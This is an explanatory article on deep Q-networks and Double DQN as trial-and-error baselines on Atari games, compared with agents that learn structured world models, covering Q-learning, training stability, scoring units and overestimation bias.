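# Deep Q-Networks as a Trial-and-Error Baseline for Learning Games, Compared with Structured World Models

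## Learning from reward alone and learning how a game works

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play a video game by trial and error. Google DeepMind presented it in 2015, with results on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) lists its inputs as the raw screen pixels, the available actions and the game score. The network uses these to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and it plays by comparing the estimates. It does not learn to predict what the game will do next.

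Other researchers build agents that learn to predict the game, using either a neural network or a readable program of objects and rules. To measure how much this knowledge helps, they often run DQN, or a modified version called Double DQN, on the same games. They sometimes report very large gaps. Understanding these gaps takes some vocabulary, most of which can be explained with a game far smaller than any on the Atari.

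### A corridor with one exit

In a simple game, five cells lie in a row, with an exit beyond the fifth. The player starts in cell 1 and can move left or right, but moving left from cell 1 hits a wall and leaves the player there. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that includes DQN, describes such a game with five terms. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, here the cell number. An *action* is a move. The *reward* is a number that follows each move, here 1 for stepping through the exit and 0 for everything else. The *transition function* gives the next state for each state and action, or the probability of each possible next state if the game involves chance. The *discount factor*, γ, makes later rewards worth less. At γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

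The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the total discounted future reward that a player can expect after taking that action and acting well from then on. Moving right from cell 5 has a Q-value of 1, because the reward comes immediately. Moving right from cell 4 has a Q-value of 0.9, and so on back to cell 1, where it is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. Bumping into the wall first would take an extra step and lower the value to 0.590. An agent with correct Q-values needs nothing else to play perfectly, because it can always take the action with the highest Q-value.

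Christopher Watkins proposed a way to learn these numbers from play in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, published the full proof that it works. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Suppose it takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and lands in state *s′*. It then changes a single entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

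The first two terms in the bracket, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the new state, add up to a fresh estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards that estimate. At α = 1 the estimate replaces the old entry. This works in a corridor, where the same move always has the same result, but in a game of chance one lucky outcome would erase what the entry had recorded from earlier outcomes.

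Now start the table at zero, set α to 1, and let the agent walk straight to the exit several times, updating as it goes. On the first walk, four of the five moves change nothing, because they earn no reward and lead to cells whose entries are still zero. Only the last move leaves a mark. On the next walk, the move from cell 4 leads to a cell with a value, and so picks one up itself. The Q-values for moving right develop like this:

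| Walks completed | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The value spreads back one cell per walk, so cell 1 reaches 0.656 only after five walks, or 25 moves. A corridor of a hundred cells would take a hundred walks.

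Those walks were lucky, because an agent whose table is all zeros has no reason to prefer right to left and can only find the exit by chance. The usual way to keep it exploring is *epsilon-greedy exploration*, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. This works well enough in the plain corridor. But if the corridor has twenty cells and any step left sends the player back to the start, a player choosing at random gets through about once in a million attempts.

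*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) states that when Q-learning explores epsilon-greedily and its table starts at zero, the reward lost to bad play can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The paper also proves that a version of Q-learning with a bonus for rarely tried actions avoids this. The exponential loss therefore comes from the exploration method, and an agent can avoid it without learning how the game works. DQN also explores epsilon-greedily, so a poor DQN score on a game with rare rewards may have little to do with its lack of a model.

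### Recording what each move does

Suppose a different agent takes the same first walk and records where each move led and what reward it earned. For example, it records that moving right from cell 1 leads to cell 2 with a reward of 0. After that one walk, it can plan without moving again. It works backwards from the exit, giving cell 5 a value of 1, cell 4 a value of 0.9, and cell 1 a value of 0.656. It learns these values from five moves instead of 25. This agent has better *sample efficiency*, meaning that it needs less experience of the game to reach a given level of play.

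The notes are a tiny *world model*, a learned predictor of the next state and reward given the current state and an action. A *trial-and-error learner* learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what those actions do to the world, or, as Watkins and Dayan put it, without having to "build maps of the domains". Learning with a world model is called model-based reinforcement learning, and learning without one is called model-free.

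The theory is broadly consistent with the corridor example. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the model-based approach can often reach the best possible sample efficiency but needs more memory and computation. In the corridor, the Q-table has ten entries, one for each cell and move, while a general table of transition probabilities needs one for every combination of cell, move and next cell, or fifty without counting the exit.

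In practice the difference is one of degree. If the trial-and-error agent remembers its five moves and, after the walk, applies the Q-learning rule to them again from last to first, one pass fills in the whole row, including the 0.656, without a model. Watkins and Dayan wrote in 1992 that there is "more of a continuum" between Q-learning and model-based methods once an agent can reuse its remembered experience. They noted that endless reuse amounts to computing the best actions for the sample of the world that the agent has observed. DQN also reuses its past moves, from a store called a replay memory. A comparison between DQN and a model-based agent therefore depends partly on how heavily each one reuses its old data.

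A list of remembered moves cannot predict the result of a move that the agent has never made. That takes a model that generalises, and kinds of model differ a good deal in how well they do this. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats structured and object-centric representations as a separate category from the continuous hidden states of many neural models. A neural world model with such hidden states is a network that has learned to predict, and it stores what it has learned in its weights and in long vectors of numbers, without explicit objects or rules. A *structured world model* consists of explicit parts such as objects, rules of contact and win conditions, often in the form of a program. Two rules would be enough for the corridor: the player moves one cell in the chosen direction unless a wall blocks the way, and touching the exit wins. Those rules would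 also hold in a corridor of fifty cells, with no further practice, whereas the Q-table and the list of moves have no entries beyond cell 5.

A structured agent's designers have to supply its vocabulary, such as "wall", "player" and "touching", before it takes a step. When the agent learns fast, some of the speed comes from this built-in knowledge.

### The Arcade Learning Environment and its units

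Most comparisons with DQN use Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software for this, known as ALE, which lets any program play games on an Atari 2600 emulator. ALE gives the agent a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, accepts one of 18 joystick actions, and typically uses the change in score as the reward. Bellemare and colleagues liked these games because they are varied and interesting to people, and because independent companies made them, so no researcher had shaped them to suit a method. The console's 128 bytes of memory hold the true state of a game, but the agent normally sees only the screen. Since a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, many agents take in several recent frames at once.

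The emulator can also save and restore a game at any point, so it can serve as a perfect world model. Bellemare and colleagues let two search methods plan with the emulator and compared them with trial-and-error learners that predate DQN. On *Asterix*, the better search method scored 290,700 and the best learner 987. Between them, the search methods beat the learners and a set of trivial policies on 49 of 55 games, but each decision took about 15 seconds of computing. Four of the six exceptions, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, were games with rare rewards that demand long plans, and full knowledge of how a game works does not help much if the search never reaches a reward.

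Comparisons of sample efficiency need a common unit of experience, but papers count either frames or agent steps. The console draws 60 frames per second. Agents usually choose an action and hold it for four or five frames, a practice called frame skipping. An *agent step* is one action chosen by the agent, so at four frames per step there are 15 steps in a second of play. A million frames is then about 4.6 hours of play and a million agent steps about 18.5 hours, so confusing the two units causes a fourfold error. "Hours of play" means time at the console's normal speed, which is a poor guide to computing time because the emulator can run up to a hundred times faster.

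Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommend measuring training in frames, including skipped ones, because designers choose how often their agents act. They warn against counting episodes, as the earliest ALE experiments did, because a better player survives longer and so gets more practice from the same number of episodes. They also object that the original ALE is deterministic, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. As a remedy, they propose "sticky actions", which make the emulator repeat the previous action at random moments.

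### Scores as a percentage of a person

Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another, so researchers rescale them. The *human-normalised score* puts random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

For example, Bellemare and colleagues reported that random play scored 712 in *H.E.R.O.*, a human beginner scored 6,087, and DISCO, one of their learning agents, scored 2,720. DISCO covered 2,008 of the 5,375 points between random play and the beginner, so its human-normalised score is 37%.

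On *Seaquest* the same agent, DISCO, scored 422, against 108 for random play and 156 for a beginner who had never touched an Atari before. The formula gives 654%, but this is high because the beginner played badly. DISCO had not mastered the game, since a search with the emulator reached 5,132. The choice of person therefore matters a lot, and DeepMind's reference for DQN was a professional games tester. A single inflated game can also raise an average. Bellemare and colleagues found that one of their methods looked far superior on average purely because of its result on *Zaxxon*, while the median was much steadier.

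### Three uses of a baseline

A *baseline* is a simpler or less informed method that researchers run on the same task for comparison. It can serve as a floor, to check that an agent has learned anything. Bellemare and colleagues used random play and an agent that held down one action for the entire game as floors. These floors can be surprisingly high. On *Asterix*, the best single action scored 650, while the human beginner scored 620. In *Tennis*, the best policy was in effect to avoid playing, since that loses no points.

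A baseline can also measure what an added component contributes, if the two agents differ only in that component. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) reports such tests on EMPA, an agent that learns a game's objects and rules as a short program in a notation called VGDL. One test replaced EMPA's purposeful exploration with epsilon-greedy exploration and left the rest unchanged. The altered agent could still learn and use a model, but it failed badly on games where a player must do several things in order before any reward appears. DQN differs from EMPA in its exploration, planning, input and built-in knowledge, so comparing the two agents' performance cannot isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

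Finally, a baseline can represent a rival account of how people learn. Learning speed alone would be weak evidence about such an account, so a comparison would also need to check whether the machine makes the kinds of mistakes people make and improves where they improve.

Published comparisons with DQN tend to shift between these uses. Tsividis and colleagues are unusually careful. They write that they include Double DQN only to quantify the gap, not as a baseline for EMPA or a serious account of human learning. They also point out that people generally finish these games within 1,000 actions, when Double DQN is still moving at random. Yet they also interpret the gap as a sign of what more human-like abilities could add, "potentially a thousand-fold gain in learning efficiency", which is a claim about how much an ingredient contributes.

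## DQN on 49 Atari games

In the twenty years before DQN, neural networks had a poor record in reinforcement learning. One early success was TD-Gammon, a 1992 program that used a neural network and a rule similar to Q-learning. It learned backgammon by playing against itself and came to play about as well as the best human players. Many researchers tried to repeat this in other domains. *DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025) recounts that they often ended up with bad play or network weights that grew towards infinity. Most of the field retreated to linear methods, which compute a value as a weighted sum of features, and worked on finding good features.

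In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind (2013) returned to neural networks and trained a separate one on each of seven Atari games. Earlier learners had relied on features that people designed. Some treated each of the console's 128 colours as a separate layer of the image. Many games draw each type of object in its own colour, so these layers came close to marking where the objects were. The new agent received only the screen and the score, and it beat those learners on all seven games. It also outscored a human expert on *Breakout*, *Enduro* and *Pong*, but scored far lower than the expert on *Q\*bert* (1,952 to 18,900) and *Seaquest* (1,705 to 28,010).

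*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2015, introduced the agent that later researchers use as a baseline. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used a larger network, trained it for longer, added a mechanism to keep the learning stable, and tested the agent on 49 games.

### From the screen to a Q-value

Some objects in Atari games appear only in odd frames or only in even ones, so DQN first combines each frame with the one before it, keeping the higher value at every pixel. It then converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. The network's input is a stack of the four latest pictures, or 28,224 numbers. Because the agent acts on every fourth frame, the stack covers about a fifth of a second of motion.

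The first three layers of the network are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The weights don't change with position, so a filter that responds to a ball will respond to it anywhere on the screen. DQN has 32 filters in its first layer and 64 in each of the next two. Their output goes to a layer of 512 units, then to an output layer that estimates a Q-value for each action the game allows (between 4 and 18). DQN computes all its Q-values in a single pass and can then choose the action with the largest, whereas some earlier designs took the action as an input and had to run the network once per action.

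A table like the one in the corridor example would not work here, because it needs a separate entry for every state and a long game rarely shows exactly the same screen twice. The network uses one set of more than 1.5 million weights for every screen, so what it learns from one screen carries over to similar ones. Sharing weights makes learning from pixels possible, but also makes it unstable.

### Keeping the training stable

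DQN turns the Q-learning rule into a quantity to minimise, called a loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights being trained and θ⁻ for an older copy of them. The average is over remembered transitions, each consisting of a state, action, reward and next state. As in the corridor, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action serves as a new estimate, or *target*. Training nudges the weights to bring the network's output closer to the target. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 100 agent steps away, less than seven seconds of play, counts for 37% of its value.

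An update to a table changes one entry, but an update to a network changes the values of many screens at once, and the next screen usually looks almost the same as the present one. Raising Q(*s*, *a*) therefore tends to raise the values at *s′* as well. Because those values are part of the target, the target rises with the estimate, and the values can oscillate or diverge. The 2015 version therefore computes its targets from a *target network*, the frozen copy θ⁻. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), which reports retraining DQN under the original conditions, gives the interval between copies as 10,000 steps. But while the copy is frozen, information about a reward can travel back only one step, except where similar screens share weights.

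Training on screens in the order they arrive causes a different problem, because consecutive screens are nearly identical. The agent's behaviour also determines what it learns from next. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, an agent that currently prefers to move left gets most of its data from the left side of the screen, and if it starts to prefer moving right, most of its data will come from the right side. This feedback can trap the network in a bad solution or make it diverge.

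The *replay memory* breaks up this pattern. DQN stores its latest million transitions and trains on random samples of them, so each batch mixes moments from many episodes and from older versions of the agent. Q-learning can use this old data because its target depends on the best next action, regardless of what the agent did next. In the settings that van Hasselt and colleagues list, DQN draws 32 transitions after every four steps, so it uses each one about eight times on average before discarding it. This reuse does part of the job of a world model.

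Two further changes limit the size of the updates. Atari scores range from single points to tens of thousands, so during training DQN records every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. It can then use one learning rate for all the games, but it receives the same reward for a 10-point target as for a 1,000-point one. DQN also limits the error in each update to between −1 and 1, so one surprising outcome cannot shift the weights too far.

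Epsilon, the probability of a random action, is used for exploration, not stability. It falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps and then stays there.

### The amount of play

Mnih and colleagues write that they trained for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, on each game. These two figures do not agree if a frame is a sixtieth of a second:

$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000}{60 \times 86{,}400} \approx 9.6 \text{ days}$$

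The explanation is in van Hasselt and colleagues' description of the same setup, which gives 50 million agent steps, or 200 million video frames:

$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000 \times 4}{60 \times 86{,}400} \approx 38.6 \text{ days}$$

The 50 million "frames" in the *Nature* paper are agent steps, each covering four game frames, so DQN played 200 million frames, or 926 hours, per game. That is more than 450 times as long as the professional tester, who practised each game for about two hours. Training took about a week per game on one graphics processor.

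DQN used the same network design and settings for all 49 games but trained a separate network from scratch on each. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on one game could not play another well. Mnih and colleagues chose the settings by an informal search on *Pong*, *Breakout*, *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Beam Rider*. DQN received the screen, the score, the number of actions and the number of remaining lives.

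### Scores on the 49 games

After training, DQN played each game 30 times for up to five minutes, choosing a random move 5% of the time. Each run began with a random number of idle moves to vary the opening. The human tester played each game about 20 times under the same time limit, without sound or pausing.

Mnih and colleagues counted DQN as comparable to a human if it scored at least 75% of the tester's score on the human-normalised scale. DQN reached that mark on 29 of the 49 games, and it beat the best earlier learning methods on 43. *Learning to Play* is therefore wrong to claim that it matched people on all 49. In the scores reprinted by van Hasselt and colleagues, DQN beat the tester on 23 games and scored between 75% and 100% on another six. Tuning on five games does not explain the result, since DQN also reached the 75% mark on 25 of the 44 games not used for tuning.

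These are the five highest and five lowest results:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Video Pinball* | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| *Boxing* | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| *Star Gunner* | 664 | 10,250 | 57,997 | 598% |
| *Robotank* | 2.2 | 11.9 | 51.6 | 509% |
| *Asteroids* | 719 | 13,157 | 1,629 | 7% |
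| *Frostbite* | 65 | 4,335 | 328 | 6% |
| *Gravitar* | 173 | 2,672 | 307 | 5% |
| *Private Eye* | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 3% |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The formula inflates DQN's *Video Pinball* result because the tester scored only 6% more than random play. That one game raises DQN's mean across the 49 games from about 193% to 241%. The median is 93.5%.

The five-minute limit also affects some results. On *Enduro*, a driving game, DQN scored 302 to the tester's 310. In separate runs without the limit, it scored about 1,000 after a fifth of the training.

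The emulator was deterministic, so DQN might also have memorised sequences of moves, and a few idle moves at the start do not vary a game much. Researchers therefore also started DQN from 100 positions in a human expert's games and let it play for up to 30 minutes. Its median human-normalised score fell to 47.5% in the results quoted by van Hasselt and colleagues, and its score on *Zaxxon* dropped from 54% to 4%. The time limit and the human reference scores also changed, so the fall does not measure memorisation alone, but it suggests that the first test overstated DQN's ability.

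### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts mattered, Mnih and colleagues trained versions of DQN with the replay memory, the target network or both switched off. They used five games and 10 million frames, tried three learning rates for each version, and kept the highest average score. They also replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer while keeping the other two parts. The scores below are as Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, lists them:

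| Game | Neither part | Target network only | Replay only | Both (DQN) | Linear layer with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| *Enduro* | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| *River Raid* | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| *Seaquest* | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| *Space Invaders* | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

Without replay or the target network, DQN learned very little, scoring 1,453 on *River Raid* compared with 1,339 for random play. Replay helped more than the target network on every game except *Seaquest*, and using both beat using either alone on all five games.

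Brunskill remarks that a deep network alone sometimes did worse than a linear learner. On *Enduro*, the deep network scored 29 and the linear learner 62, but only the linear learner used replay and a target network. With both, the deep network scored 1,006. On *Breakout*, the linear learner barely beat random play even with both, so replay and a target network achieve little without a network that can extract useful features from the screen.

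Replay was essential to DQN's design, but learning can be stable without it. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) tests agents that use each transition once and then discard it. After 40 million frames, the best of them scored 326% on *Assault* and 617% on *Kangaroo*, against 78% and 215% for DQN. Their networks were also trained to predict their own future hidden states, and without that training the same learner scored only 21% and 36%. A small amount of prediction therefore seems to have made up for the lack of replay, which makes the distinction between trial-and-error learning and learning a model less clear.

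### Later agents and the same games

DQN's scores are now far from the best. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compares several agents after 200 million frames, the amount of play DQN had, on a version of the games with sticky actions. On *Amidar*, DQN scored 1,269 and the human reference 1,720. Rainbow, which adds a set of published improvements to DQN, scored 2,390. DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model, scored 3,612. The highest score, 14,387, came from BTR + RISE, which also learns by trial and error. A low DQN score on a game therefore shows what one early version of trial-and-error learning could do, not the limit of the approach.

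*Agent57* (2020) presented the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games of the wider Atari benchmark, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent played 90 billion frames of each game, about 47 years at normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, an agent that needs far fewer frames. On *Asterix*, MEME scored 861,781 after 200 million frames, more than Agent57 after 90 billion. On *Alien*, it reached only about a sixth of Agent57's score.

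Even these agents look weaker when compared with expert players. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gives scores on a scale where 100% is the human world record. Agent57's median is 44% on that scale, and the median of a later agent, LBC, is 65%.

Researchers working on hard Atari games now tend to use stronger baselines than DQN. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compares its agent on ten difficult games with DreamerV3 and two descendants of DQN, Rainbow and IQN. Researchers working on structured world models have kept using DQN and Double DQN as baselines for longer.

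### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player explores an underground pyramid and scores nothing until reaching a key on the far side of the opening room. To get there, the player must climb ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a rolling skull.

Suppose that reaching the first reward takes ten specific moves in a row, and that there are six actions to choose from at each step. A player who picks actions uniformly at random will succeed with probability

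$$\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{60{,}466{,}176}$$

or about once in 60 million tries. DQN's entire training, 50 million steps, would fit only five million tries of ten steps each. An agent that played at random the whole time would have roughly an 8% chance of succeeding even once.

DQN's chances are worse, since it plays at random only at the beginning. Once epsilon has fallen to 0.1, it takes any particular action other than the one with the highest estimated value with probability 0.1 ÷ 6, or one in sixty. Ten such actions in a row would happen about once in 600 quadrillion tries. The odds improve if the right action happens to have the highest estimate at some of the steps, but before the first reward nothing in the training makes that more likely. In the real game, the route to the key takes many more than ten agent steps, which lowers the odds, but many different sequences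 of moves reach it, which raises them.

The other parts of DQN cannot make up for the missing reward. If every transition in the replay memory has a reward of zero, the targets are only the network's own discounted estimates, which shrink towards zero. The corridor agent had the same problem before its first exit.

*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) gives direct evidence that finding the reward is the main difficulty. It let a deep reinforcement learner start from saved points in human games, so that the learner did not have to begin far from any reward. The learner then learned to play the most difficult Atari games successfully. Exploration does not explain every failure, however. Random play earns 719 points on *Asteroids*, so rewards are easy to find there, but DQN scored only 7%. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a clear case of failed exploration,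 which is one reason researchers have since used it to test world models written as programs.

### What the trained network contains

Mnih and colleagues plotted DQN's Q-values during a rally in *Pong*. While the ball is moving towards DQN's paddle, all the actions have values of about 0.7. A moment later, when the paddle has to move up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stays high, while the value of "down" falls to −0.9 because moving down would lose the point. These values are enough to choose a good action, but they only forecast reward and contain no information about where the ball would go.

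In the corridor, moving right from cell 4 has a Q-value of 0.9 because it leads to a cell one step from the exit. If that move instead teleported the player to another cell one step from an exit, the value would still be 0.9. Two games with different rules can therefore have identical Q-values, and an agent that stores only those values cannot tell the games apart.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN does not even learn that the skull is bad. The network can rank the actions, but it does not predict what happens when the player touches a skull. In other games, the danger would at least show up as a lower Q-value, but here dying and walking past the skull have almost the same training target. DQN treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode, so the target for the fatal move is just its reward, which is zero. The targets for harmless moves are close to zero too, because DQN has never found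 a reward.

The hidden layers might still encode something about how a game works, even though the network isn't trained to output it. Some plots of the network's value estimates look like foresight. In *Seaquest*, the 2013 network's estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked just before a torpedo hit it, and then fell. In *Breakout*, the 2015 agent learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce along the top and clear many bricks. Its estimate rose from about 17 to 21 just before the ball broke through. The plots can't show whether the agent was planning with a model, because an agent that had often seen a nearly finished tunnel followed by a burst of points would produce the same pattern.

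Mnih and colleagues also examined DQN's last hidden layer. They let the network play *Space Invaders* for two hours and compared the layer's activity across screens using t-SNE, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map. Screens that looked alike tended to land together. So did some that looked different but promised similar rewards, such as screens near the end of a level that differed mainly in the state of the player's bunkers, which matter little by then. The network also gave high values to both full and nearly cleared screens. Mnih and colleagues explain the high values for nearly cleared screens by saying the network learned that clearing a screen brings a new wave of enemies. The new wave is part of the game's dynamics, but the network may have learned only to associate nearly empty screens with coming points.

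These maps show that the hidden layer organises screens by appearance and by value, but not that it encodes what an action will do. A more direct test is a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some fact, such as the ball's next position, from the hidden activity. Mnih and colleagues did not run this test in either paper. A successful probe would also need to be compared with one trained on the raw input, because four stacked frames already reveal the ball's speed and direction.

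A program can also score well without a hidden model of the game. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) identified the assumptions about images built into DQN's network and wrote them into a fixed set of simple features. A linear learner using these features performed competitively with DQN, so much of DQN's advantage over earlier linear learners may have come from a better way of describing the screen.

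## Double DQN: correcting overestimated action values

DQN computes its training target from the highest of its Q-value estimates for the next screen. Those estimates always contain errors, and the highest is usually an overestimate, so DQN's Q-values tend to be too high. Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2015, changes one term in the target to reduce this overestimation.

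### The highest of several noisy estimates

The Atari joystick allows up to 18 actions. Suppose that in some state all 18 are equally good, with a true Q-value of 10, and that the network's estimate of each is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The estimates are right on average, but DQN uses only the highest. The highest error is below some number *x* only if all 18 errors are, and each error is below *x* with probability (1 + *x*)/2. So

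$$P(\text{highest error} \le x) = \left(\frac{1+x}{2}\right)^{18}$$

The chance that none of the 18 estimates is too high is one in 262,144, so the highest is almost certainly an overestimate. With *m* actions, its average error is (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1). For 18 actions that is 17/19, or about 0.895, so DQN would value the state at about 10.9 instead of 10. With four actions the average error would be 0.6.

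DQN multiplies this value by the discount factor before adding it to the target. If errors can reach *e* in either direction, the target is too high by up to

$$\gamma\, e\, \frac{m-1}{m+1} = 0.99 \times 1 \times \frac{17}{19} \approx 0.886$$

Van Hasselt and colleagues take this upper bound from a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz. The overestimate is largest when all actions are equally good. If one action were better than all the others by more than 2, it would always have the highest estimate, and its error would average zero.

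Overestimation does not require random noise. If the errors in a state sum to zero but are not all zero, at least one is positive, so the highest estimate is still too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that the overestimate is at least √(*C*/(*m* − 1)), where *C* is the average squared error and *m* is the number of actions. For 18 actions and errors of the size in the example, the overestimate is at least 0.14.

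They also demonstrated the effect without any randomness. They took ten actions with identical true values and fitted a curve for each action to exact values at a few sample states, leaving out different states for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves, which passed through every sample, overshot even more between the samples. DQN's network is also a flexible function that learns from a limited sample of screens, so it can overestimate action values even in a deterministic game.

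### How the error spreads

The Q-learning rule carries errors back one state at a time, just as it carried back the value of the exit in the corridor. If each state in a chain has 18 equally good actions, and the estimates in the last state are right on average, the target for a move into that state is 0.886 too high. The network learns this target, again with errors of up to 1 either way, so its estimates one state earlier are centred 0.886 too high. The highest of them is then about 1.78 too high, and the next target back includes 99% of that error.

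| Moves back from the last state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate in the target | 0.89 | 1.76 | 2.63 | 8.47 | 56.2 |

In a very long chain the overestimate approaches 88.6, while no true Q-value can exceed 100 because DQN's rewards are at most 1 per step. The overestimate is smaller in real games, because their actions are rarely all equally good and repeated training averages out some of the errors.

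If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would play as before, since only the order of the actions matters. Uneven errors can change that order. Suppose one move leads to a familiar screen worth 5, which the network estimates correctly, and another leads to an unfamiliar screen worth 4.5, where the estimates are as noisy as in the example. After discounting, the first move has a target of 4.95 and the second an average target of 5.34, so the agent learns to prefer the worse move.

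DQN's overestimates differ from the bonuses that some exploration methods use to push an agent towards unfamiliar screens. Those methods add a bonus to uncertain actions before the agent has tried them. DQN's errors appear only after an update, and van Hasselt and colleagues call them "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

### Picking with one network and scoring with the other

Taking a maximum combines two jobs: picking the best action and reading off its value. Writing them separately makes the difference between the two targets easy to see:

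$$y^{\text{DQN}} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-);\ \theta^-\big)$$

$$y^{\text{Double DQN}} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

Here "arg max" means the action with the highest estimated value. DQN uses the target network θ⁻ both to pick the next action and to score it. Double DQN picks the action with the network in training, θ, and still scores it with the target network. Everything else stays the same, including the loss, the replay memory and epsilon-greedy exploration.

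Suppose the network in training picks "jump left" because its estimate for that action is 0.9 too high. If the target network's errors were independent, its estimate for "jump left" would be as likely to be too low as too high, and the overestimate would vanish on average. The value can even be too low, because when the actions' true values differ, the network in training sometimes picks a worse action, whose value is below the true maximum.

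Double DQN adapts Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010 for tables of Q-values. That method keeps two tables, updates one at random with each experience, and uses the other to evaluate the action that the updated table selects. Double DQN needs no extra network because it uses DQN's existing target network for this evaluation. However, the target network is an older copy of the network in training, so the two share many errors. Just after each copy they are identical, and Double DQN computes the same target as DQN.

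### Values and scores on Atari

To measure the overestimation, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN and Double DQN under the original DQN conditions and recorded each agent's average value estimate at regular intervals. After training, they ran the best version of each agent and calculated the discounted reward it actually collected from each state it visited. Unbiased estimates would match these returns on average. DQN's estimates ended well above its returns, and they found some overestimation in all 49 games. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to its returns, which were often higher than DQN's.

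On *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, DQN's scores fell as its value estimates rose, and the estimates grew so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. Double DQN learned much more stably. Because the two agents differed only in how they computed the learning target, this is good evidence that overestimation caused DQN's scores to fall. Overestimation does not always hurt performance, however, since DQN played *Pong* perfectly while slightly overestimating its values.

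The researchers then compared human-normalised scores on the 49 games in the same two tests used for DQN: five minutes of play after a few idle moves, and up to 30 minutes of play starting from positions a human expert had reached.

| Test | Statistic | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle moves, 5 minutes | Median | 93.5% | 114.7% | not tested |
| Idle moves, 5 minutes | Mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | not tested |
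| Human positions, 30 minutes | Median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human positions, 30 minutes | Mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The untuned Double DQN kept the settings DeepMind chose for DQN, which if anything put it at a disadvantage. The tuned version updated the target network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000, which gave the two networks more time to diverge. It also explored less (epsilon fell to 0.01 instead of 0.1) and shared one constant term among all the actions in the output layer. Its extra gain is therefore only partly due to reduced overestimation.

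*Learning to Play* reports that Double DQN's average score is about twice DQN's, or four times with tuning. The means in the second test support this, but in the first test the mean rose by only 37%, or 89 percentage points. Of those points, 54 came from *Video Pinball* alone, where the score rose from 2,539% to 5,165%.

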